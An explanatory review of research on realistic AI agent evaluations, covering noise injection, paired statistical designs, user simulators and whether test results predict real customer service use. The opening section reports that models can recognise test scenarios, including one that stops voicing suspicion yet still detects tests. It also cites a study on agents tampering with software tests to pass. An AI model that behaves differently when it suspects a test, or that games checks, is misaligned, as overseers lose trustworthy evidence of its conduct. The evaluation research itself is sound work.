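The closest experiment to adding noise to customers' messages is in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*. The researchers built a generator from examples of real chat messages so that simulated users would write more like real people. The first message, judged alone, became almost indistinguishable from a real one, but whole conversations became no more convincing. The share of the judge's explanations that cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but the judge still cited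 the harmful subject matter and stories that unfolded too neatly.

The table collects the main results. The teams used different judges and different real transcripts, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Source | What became more realistic | Model judging | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Instructions, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 32.8 |
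| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Every message and tool result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Every message and tool result | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Every message and tool result | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Every message and tool result | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* | User's first message, judged alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 47 |
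| Williams and colleagues | Simulated tool results in coding work | GPT-5.4 | 11.6 | 49.5 |

Williams and colleagues came closest to 50% because their tool simulator could use the original conversation, the actual code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to the company's network services. Few test builders have all of these. An insurer could assemble something similar for a private test, but it couldn't publish the result.

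A model can stop voicing suspicion that it is being tested and still be able to recognise the test. In one version of the method, Ahlqvist and colleagues reduced Claude Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion from 19% to under 1%, but in direct comparisons the model still picked out the test 89% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasonable use of such scores. Beam's developers compare the rate of voiced suspicion in their tests with the rate in real traffic, and treat a high rate in a test as a sign that the scenario is contrived, but they don't treat a low rate as proof that the model suspects nothing.

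The task itself can also reveal that a scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as implausible tool results. When they copied ordinary coding tasks from real use into a more realistic simulation, even the best model identified the simulated version only 62% of the time, not far above guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios. For the insurer, noise might make a routine application look real, but an invitation to falsify a customer's revenue could look like a test even in a real archive.

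Newer models seem harder to fool, even with ordinary tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 compare each simulation with the original. Neither of their two methods alone raised the win rate above 20% for these models. Differences in the simulation and transcripts may explain part of the gap from the earlier result.

It is also uncertain whether the extra realism changes what an agent does. Kissane and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would tamper with software tests to make its code pass, and found no significant difference between the more and less realistic versions. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5. But their method also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 was more willing to go along with.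 The GPT-5.5 conversations also drifted away from the behaviour the test was meant to examine, and their score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A builder who uses a program to make the noise more realistic has to check afterwards that the task and its answer key are still the same.

None of these experiments adds logged typos, acronyms or misfiled documents to an invented office archive and measures whether agents become less suspicious. The insurer could do this privately by showing a model pairs of transcripts, one from a real application and one from the test, and calculating the win rate with the clean corpus and again with the noisy one. If the rate rose only from 5% to 8%, the noise would have done little to hide the test, and the insurer could use the model's explanations to decide what to change next.

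## Measuring what the noise costs an agent

An agent may score low on a noisy test because of the noise, because it misapplies the underwriting rules, or because the answer key is wrong. To measure how much the noise lowers the score, the insurer has to run the same tasks without the noise. UNDERWRITE lacks this control.

An agent's score on noisy tasks can be misleading on its own. On the office tasks of Xu and colleagues, noise lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score by 27.6 points, from 64.0 to 36.4, but lowered Kimi-K3's by only one point, from 40.0 to 39.0. The two models' noisy scores are similar, but Kimi's is low mostly because it had trouble with the tasks even without noise.

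### The paired design

In a paired design, the agent attempts a clean and a degraded version of each task, as with FaulT-Bench's rewritten tickets, and the builder compares the results task by task. The builder keeps the model, tools, step limits and grading the same and changes only one kind of noise at a time. If the builder shortens "certificate of insurance" to "COI" and also misfiles the document, either change could explain a failure.

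Some differences between the versions are harder to avoid. For example, a simulated customer may mention the revenue in one and forget it in the other. Shim and colleagues had a model check every conversation for the facts the task required, and regenerated any in which the user had left one out. The builder should count the discarded conversations in each version, because an agent that gives up too early could otherwise get a second chance unnoticed.

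The grading may also have to change when the noise removes a fact. In one task that Xu and colleagues altered, the agent needed a missing figure to value a company acquisition. The correct answer was still $5,871.6 million, but the agent had to ask for the figure first. The measured loss in such a task includes any failure to ask, which the clean version doesn't test.

An agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version of their test questions once, and they acknowledge that this can't separate chance from the effect of the changes. The builder should therefore run both the clean and noisy versions of each task several times. The differences between clean runs show how much the results vary without any noise.

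### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose the insurer's agent attempts 200 tasks, once in a clean version and once in a degraded version. In the degraded version, the customer's first message leaves out a fact that is still in the customer database. The agent solves 160 of the clean tasks and 140 of the degraded ones.

| | Solved when degraded | Failed when degraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
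| Solved when clean | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Failed when clean | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The loss is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. The agent probably failed the 10 tasks in the clean version by chance, and some of the 30 failures in the degraded version were probably due to chance too. Subtracting the 10 from the 30 allows for this.

The standard error measures how much the loss would vary if the builder repeated the test with other tasks of the same kind. With b = 30, c = 10 and n = 200, it is:

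SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √38 / 200 ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to each side of the estimate, so the noise lowers the agent's score by between about 4 and 16 points. If the noise had no effect, the 40 tasks with different results would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about 0.2% of the time.

An unpaired comparison would use 200 clean tasks and 200 different degraded ones. With the same success rates, its standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.043, and the interval would run from 1.6 to 18.4 points. This interval is wider than the paired one because one set might happen to contain harder tasks. In a paired design, a hard task tends to lower both results, which cancels much of the effect of difficulty. The unpaired comparison would need about 390 tasks in each version to match the paired design's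 precision.

With several runs, the builder can compare the share of successes on each task. A task that the agent solves in four of four clean runs and two of four degraded runs counts as a loss of 0.5. Extra runs reduce the effect of chance, but extra tasks reduce the margin more. If chance accounts for half of the variance in this example, four runs of each version would reduce the margin from 6.0 to 4.8 points. Running four times as many tasks, once per version, would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 3.0.

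A measured loss of 10 points may be due to chance. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports that difficult personas lowered GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points on airline tasks, but the interval for that loss runs from −7.2 to 27.8. Because it includes zero, the personas may have done no harm. On telephone company tasks, the loss was 25.3 points, with an interval from 12.3 to 38.9. Both intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculates the loss each time.

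The tasks an agent fails only when they are degraded are also the best ones to read. Xu and colleagues examined 30 such failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the agent rarely questioned the altered input and often passed false information along without checking it.

### When two kinds of noise combine

Two kinds of noise together can reduce an agent's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially when each removes the information the agent would use to handle the other. Suppose Dana's message doesn't mention open flame. The agent can still read "open-flame roofing: no" in Calder's record. If instead the message mentions open flame but the record contains only "OFR: N", the agent can rely on the message. With both changes, the agent has to look up the acronym or ask Dana. The table shows invented success rates for 200 tasks like this.

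| | Full term in the record | Acronym in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the message | 80% | 76% |
| Fact missing from the message | 70% | 56% |

The acronym alone lowers the success rate by 4 points and the missing fact alone lowers it by 10, so the rate with both would be 66% if the effects simply added. The actual rate is 56%, and the extra 10-point drop is called the interaction. It equals the drop from the missing fact when the acronym is present (20 points) minus the drop when it is absent (10 points). Both figures are uncertain, so the interaction is harder to measure than a single drop. If each figure had a margin of error of 6 points and their errors were independent, the interaction would have a margin of about 8.5 points.

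The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If both kinds of noise mainly affect the same difficult tasks, the first will already have caused some of the failures that the second would cause alone.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested four models on clean questions, questions in the style of an English learner, questions with typos, and questions with both. On school mathematics, the losses from learner style and from typos added up, on average, to almost exactly the combined loss. On general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's combined loss was about 11 points smaller than the sum. In open conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2's combined loss was 0.15 points larger than the sum on a five-point scale. But human reviewers found that only 60–73% of the learner-style questions, depending on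 the version, kept their meaning and key information, so part of the measured loss comes from damaged questions.

The interaction also depends on the model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) combined a required answer format, an assigned role and urgent wording in programming tasks. Some combinations lowered the scores of GPT-4o and its smaller version by 3 to 12 points more than the sum of the separate effects, while the GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect. Romanou and colleagues found that reversing the order of two changes to the same question sometimes led to a quite different drop in performance, so the log should record the order.

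There is little evidence on agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined reworded requests with tool faults and reported a fall from 96.88% to 84.0%. The test had only 20 tasks, with two runs per agent in each condition. The paper also gives 96.88% both for runs without faults and for an average that seems to include runs with faults, so a reader can't calculate how rewording and faults interact.

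Testing every combination of noise soon takes a lot of runs. Four kinds of noise, each present or absent, give 16 versions of a task, so 200 tasks with four runs of each version would take 12,800 runs. The insurer could start by testing each kind separately, then add the pairs that are common in its log, such as typos and missing facts, and pairs in which both kinds affect the same fact.

### Consistency over repeated runs

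An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves the same task every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k runs. If it solved the task in c of n runs, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeds. The builder then averages this share over all tasks. The table compares two invented agents that attempt four tasks four times each.

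| Agent | Successes on each task | Average success | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Agent B's four runs on a task form six possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, which gives 50%. Agent A is easier to manage because the insurer can send the fourth kind of task to a clerk.

The difference can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

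They also made cosmetic changes to the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. One of the three runs in the changed group still used the original desktop, so the full effect is probably larger. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from ability by dividing pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, by average success. Claude's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

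### Different ways to fail

Agents with the same average can also fail in very different ways. Gruenbaum and colleagues had nine models answer 33 questions about one generated company, using its simulated sales, support and call systems. Each model answered every question three times, so the three columns after the model's name are counts of outcomes out of 99.

| Model | Wrong answer | No valid answer | Refused an answerable question | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
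|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 76.8 | 61.6–90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 0 | 13 | 69.7 | 54.5–83.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 21 | 10 | 67.7 | 52.5–81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | 67.7 | 51.5–82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 16 | 17 | 66.7 | 50.5–81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 7 | 13 | 63.6 | 47.5–78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 5 | 12 | 56.6 | 40.4–72.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 14 | 27 | 3 | 55.6 | 39.4–71.7 |
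| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41 | 2 | 14 | 42.4 | 27.3–58.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sol gave 17 wrong answers, while Opus gave one and left 21 runs without a valid answer. The insurer can pass an application to a clerk if the agent gives no answer, but if the agent confidently approves a roofer who uses open flame, the insurer may not notice the mistake until there is a fire. The builder should therefore report correct, wrong and missing answers separately for the clean and degraded versions.

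The number of unanswered runs depends partly on the limits, which were 25 turns and 40 tool calls in this test. Noise that makes an agent search longer can push it over one of them, even if it would have found the answer eventually.

Noise can also make an agent use more tokens (the units of text a model processes) even when it succeeds. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on its successful noisy runs than on its successful clean ones. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase.

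Noise can also lead an agent to ask needless questions. An agent that asks Dana to repeat everything may stay accurate but lose the customer. The builder can count a question as needless if the answer was already in the conversation or in a record the agent should have checked. The total number of questions isn't enough to measure this, because the same question may be needless in the clean version and necessary in the degraded one.

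### Changes in ranking and the number of tasks

An insurer choosing between agents most needs to know whether noise changes which one is best. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on office tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first on the clean tasks, scoring 88.0, but seventh with noise, scoring 47.0. The ranking can also depend on the kind of noise. On the customer-service tasks Wang and colleagues used, Qwen3-Max with reasoning was six points ahead of GPT-5.2 both without noise and with user noise, but five points behind with tool noise. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

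Models with similar scores can also change rank by chance, so the builder should check how often the ranking changes between clean runs. In a small test by Gruenbaum and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%, but only three of the 36 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 36 comparisons between equally good models would produce about two false differences at the usual 5% threshold.

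All three significant differences involved GPT-5.4 Mini, which trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 34.3 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 27.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 21.2. Claude Opus 5 beat Mini by more than Sonnet 4.6 did, but its lead was not statistically significant. The tests were paired, so the result depended on both the size of the gap and how consistently one model beat the other on the same questions.

Repeating the questions added little precision. If the 99 answers from Claude Opus 4.8 had been independent, the interval for its score would have been about 69–85%. The published interval of 61.6–90.9% is close to what 33 answers would give, because a model that fails a question once usually fails it again. If the insurer had run 33 tasks instead of 200 and seen the same proportions, its 10-point loss would have had a margin of error of about 15 points, so it couldn't have told whether the noise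 had done any harm.

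## Whether results on noisy tests predict real use

Once the insurer knows how far noise lowers its agent's score, it still has to work out how the agent will do with real customers. Transfer is how well a test result predicts performance in real use.

A test can predict the success rate, the ranking of several agents or the kinds of failure, and it may get only one of these right. If every agent scores ten points higher in the test than in real use, the success rates are wrong but the ranking is right. An agent may also fail a quarter of inquiries both in the test and in real use, but for different reasons. If it misreads acronyms in the test but gives up on impatient customers in real use, the money the insurer spends on a better glossary will not reduce the failures in real use.

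### Weighting scores by real frequency

The simplest estimate of the real success rate multiplies the agent's score in each condition by the share of real inquiries in that condition, then adds the results:

estimated success rate = Σ (real frequency × score)

The table shows an invented example.

| Inquiries | Real frequency | Agent's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 0.90 | 0.450 |
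| Vague | 35% | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| Vague, with acronyms in the files | 15% | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| All | 100% | | 0.755 |

The insurer can expect the agent to handle about 75.5% of inquiries correctly. A plain average of the three scores gives 0.667, which is too low because the hardest condition counts for a third instead of 15%. Equal weights can also reverse a ranking. A second agent with scores of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.52 has a higher plain average than the first (0.687) but a slightly lower weighted estimate (0.746).

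With 200 tasks in these proportions, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Taking the frequencies from a log of only 400 inquiries raises it to about 5.7 points, so most of the random error comes from the number of tasks. The margin doesn't cover systematic errors, and several are likely.

| Problem | Example at the insurer | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The frequencies change | Clean inquiries fall to 40% and the hardest rise to 25% | The real rate is now 70.5% |
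| A condition is missing | The test has no contradictory figures | Too high if the agent handles them badly |
| The noise has the wrong strength | Real customers leave out two facts, simulated ones leave out one | Too high |
| The noise is worst-case, not representative | A search program chose the most harmful wording | Too low |
| Noisy inquiries are also harder in other ways | Owners who write vaguely often do several kinds of work | Too high |
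| The simulated customer is too helpful | Dana answers every question at once | Too high |
| The key and the real outcome differ | The agent reaches "eligible" after Dana has gone to another insurer | Too high |

A good log helps get the frequencies and strength of the noise right. The simulated customer is harder to correct, and researchers have studied it the most.

### 451 people in the customer's place

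In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 adults in the United States played the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the user, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. It did worse than with people when the user was played by one of four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues think those four models had trouble following the instructions for their roles, so the lower rates aren't a sign of realism.

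The researchers also averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a simulator matches people. Four scores compare behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the customers' ratings of the agent. The sixth compares outcomes, using the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

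| Customer | Match in style (0–100) | Gap in success rates (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 | 71.1 |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 22.0 | 59.8 |

The index is a poor guide for an insurer that wants to know the success rate. GPT-4o resembled people in style much less than most other models in the table did, but its gap in success rates was nearly as small as the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index and a much larger gap.

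Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a simulator more realistic by telling GPT-5 Mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. A builder who makes Dana hesitant and reluctant without measuring the result could also make the estimate worse.

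The participants often disagreed with the answer key. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that were failures according to the key, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that were successes. The key may still be right, because a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record. But if the insurer bases test scores on a database, they could differ from customers' ratings of the live agent even if the test is realistic.

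The participants were also playing roles, with no real flight or parcel at stake. The researchers used a language model to discard conversations with poor role-playing, which may have removed some of the least patient people. The success rate with real customers could therefore be lower than 63.6%. Because people talked to only one agent, the study doesn't establish whether simulated customers rank agents as people would. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents on many tasks with simulators, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of them.

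### Errors that cancel out

The choice of simulator can affect the score about as much as the noise does. In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent solved 67.0% of 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In the earlier example, noise lowered the score of the insurer's agent by 10 points. If the insurer switched simulators between the clean and noisy runs, it could easily miss a drop of that size or measure one that doesn't exist.

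The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each played the customer in four of 18 tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and picked three with each success rate, from 0% to 100%. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks like a fairly small error.

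The errors were much larger at some levels. On tasks the agent had never solved with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap across the levels was 15.1 points. Chance explains some of the gap on the never-solved tasks, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, but 30.8% is probably too high for chance alone. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall average, but they might not for an insurer with a different mix of easy and hard inquiries.

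The success rate also depended on how the participants spoke. It was 50.6% for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A single estimate for all the insurer's customers could therefore be accurate on average but hide poor service for some of them.

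### Customers who can walk away

Real customers can change their minds, but a participant told to return a parcel can't decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simulators reproduce these changes of mind, using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

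Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher on average for customers who later paid and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Among the customers who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. These customers were weighing up the offer in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones.

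This could distort how agents rank as well as their success rates. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A pushy agent would therefore look better in the test than a patient one, even if it drove real customers away.

Chen's main measure, the difference between the two groups, is harder to interpret. The simulator has no information about who will pay later, so even a perfect one would sometimes write a buyer's message for a customer who was about to leave, and the reverse. Its messages would therefore be too keen for customers who leave and not keen enough for those who buy. The overall bias is more convincing because the simulated messages were too keen for both groups.

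When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the overall bias fell to about a fifth, but the difference between the groups barely changed. Chen concludes that better prompts can't fix the problem. But a simulator with the right average and no knowledge of the outcome would produce much the same pattern, so the prompt may have worked better than Chen suggests. The insurer could try the prompt and compare the share of simulated customers who give up with the share who do so in its log.

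### Customers who argue

Suppose Dana claims that the small-business policy covers work on flat roofs. A real customer in her position is more likely to object if the agent says she is wrong than if it agrees. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked for this pattern in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared users' replies with those that simulators wrote at the same point.

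| Who replied | Pushed back after the assistant disagreed (%) | Pushed back after it agreed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The first three rows cover about 1,800 conversations and the Claude rows about 200. Luna's pushback didn't depend on whether the assistant agreed, although Luna sometimes insisted less directly, by restating its request. Counting those replies as pushback would close about half the gap with real users.

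Luna, the simulated user, objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant wrongly disagreed with the user, Luna pushed back 48.8% of the time and real users 23.8%. When the assistant agreed with the user's mistaken claim, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time and real users 12.2%, so Luna often corrected a claim it was supposed to believe.

At the insurer, such a customer would make the agent look better than it is. If the agent wrongly confirmed that the policy covered flat roofs, the simulated Dana might correct it and the task could still succeed, while the real Dana would probably be pleased and say nothing. The size of this effect is uncertain because Huang used language models to judge both the replies and the assistant's correctness, and chose to compare replies by correctness only after seeing the data. The conversations were also general chats, not customer service.

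Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users, but it still didn't object more when the assistant disagreed. A builder who gets the overall rate right therefore also has to check what triggers the pushback.

### More human-like customers, less accurate results

The evolved personas from Persona Policies could pass for people but may still give an inaccurate success rate. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods with 483 of the human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues. Their own method, CUE, converts a real conversation into a list of numbers representing the person's behavior, then turns the numbers into written instructions for a simulator. RealUserSim, another method in the comparison, extracts a persona from a real conversation.

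The agent succeeded in 61% of the human conversations. The table shows how far each method's results were from the human results when each of two models played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Method | Turing-test score (lower is more human-like) | Error in success rate (points) | Error in the share of failures caused by the customer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | No persona | 0.44 | 9 | 8 |
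| GPT-5.4 Mini | Persona Policies | 0.09 | 22 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 0.24 | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.18 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | No persona | 0.38 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Persona Policies | 0.17 | 34 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 0.32 | 32 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.14 | 12 | 6 |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, the most human-like simulated customers gave the least accurate success rate, and the least human-like ones tied for the most accurate. With Gemini, CUE had a clearly smaller error than no persona, but with Llama 3.1 8B, no persona had the smallest error of all. One possible reason, based on the last column, is that a simulated customer who forgets part of the request or withholds an email address may sound human but makes the task fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

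CUE also had an advantage in these results because it had read the completed human conversation before replaying it. With newly generated customers, its errors in the success rate were still only 10 and 12 points, so this advantage probably doesn't explain its performance.

The study also has some of the best evidence on kinds of failure. With GPT-5.4 Mini and newly generated customers, CUE's mix of agent failures differed from the human mix by 18%, compared with 24% for customers with no persona. But when the agent failed with both a person and the matching simulated customer, it often failed in different ways. The best method scored only 0.24 out of 1 for agreement on the kind of failure. A simulated test may therefore give the insurer a reasonable list of common failures but not show which customers will trigger them.

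A language model labelled the failures, although researchers reviewed batches of the labels while developing the categories. The comparison with people used only one agent, so Kantharuban and Mueller could not test whether a more accurate success rate leads to a more accurate ranking of agents.

### Does the ranking carry over?

Some of the evidence on rankings comes from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organisers then ran a hidden one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

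For the 20 teams in the planning part, the correlation between the two tests was 0.69. The agents' order stayed fairly similar, even though scores were on average 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For the 13 teams in the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but its interval ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so this is very weak evidence. Patel and colleagues propose judging agents by how well their rank on one set of tasks predicts their rank on another. Real use may differ from the hidden test more than the two tests differed from each other.

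*UserArena* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real customers. A shopping platform had compared two ways of ranking products in an A/B test, which shows each version to a different group of customers. The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 simulated users and measured the change in how often they clicked on products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real change, the next best 30%, and the worst less than 1%. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna overestimated the change.

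Almost all of these simulators correctly identified the better version, but most predicted the increase in clicks too poorly to be useful. This was only one comparison, though, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of identifying the better version.

### Test scores next to production results

The most direct evidence on customer service comes from Nubank, a bank whose agents answer questions about cards in Brazil. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of an agent that the bank had already used. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 with Snowglobe, a program that simulates the customer and the tool results. A language model graded both sets on the same five criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card.

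The researchers report a high correlation between the simulated and real scores of the four versions. Snowglobe also matched the real order better than a language model with simpler instructions did. But with only four versions, random scores would produce the correct order one time in 24.

The bank then chose a new model by comparing 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and tried the selected model on real customers. The share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Simulation helped the bank find a better model than the one it had, but the result doesn't show that the ranking of the 29 was right, because customers didn't try the rejected ones.

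Satisfaction rose even more in an earlier live test. The bank's new card agent, improved with the help of simulation, raised the score for willingness to recommend the service by 36.69 points. But the new agent also handled a wider range of requests than the old one, so simulation doesn't explain the whole gain. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of noise, because the researchers didn't run a version of the simulated customers without it.

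Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, did change the amount of noise in its tests. Its agent investigates faults, such as a program that has run out of memory. The company's first tests contained only the data related to the cause of each fault. Barton reports in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the agent did better in these tests than in real investigations.

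Datadog then added data from other components that belonged to the same team or platform, or just had similar names. This noise was real data from the same systems. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, and Barton writes that the tests became "predictive of production behavior".

The published figures don't show that noise makes tests predictive. Barton doesn't give the pass rate before or after, the success rate in production, or any measure of how well the pass rate predicts it. The 11% could be a relative change, which would lower an 80% pass rate to about 71%, or a drop of 11 percentage points, which would lower it to 69%.

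The tests also changed. Datadog could not add noise to many of the old cases because the original data had expired, so it discarded and regenerated cases, ending up with 35% fewer. If the lost cases were easier than the others, the pass rate would have fallen even without noise. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because with an initial pass rate of 80%, the agent would have had to pass more than 95% of the lost cases for their removal alone to lower the rate to 71%. Running the agent on the same remaining cases with and without noise would have settled the question.

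### Agents trained on injected noise

A noisy test may predict real use less well once developers train agents on similar noise. An agent could learn to check doubtful information, which would help with real customers, or it could learn the patterns of the program that generates the noise. Chen and colleagues compared agents trained on a mix of clean and noisy runs with agents trained only on clean runs. The table gives the average success rate across six settings, including shops, airlines and food delivery.

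| Model | Training | Clean tasks (%) | Noisy tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean runs only | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean and noisy runs | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean runs only | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean and noisy runs | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Most of the improvement on noisy tasks came from training in general. For the larger model, clean training raised the success rate on noisy tasks by 6.0 points, and adding noise to the training raised it by another 4.7. Adding noise also raised the success rate on clean tasks by 1.8 points. This gain is small, but it is useful evidence that the agent learned more than familiarity with the noise, because clean tasks have none.

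The gain on noisy tasks is harder to interpret because every kind of noise in the training also appears in the test, AgentNoiseBench. The training and test tasks also came from the same two benchmarks, and the two research teams overlap. The researchers didn't reserve any kind of noise for testing only, and no real customers took part.

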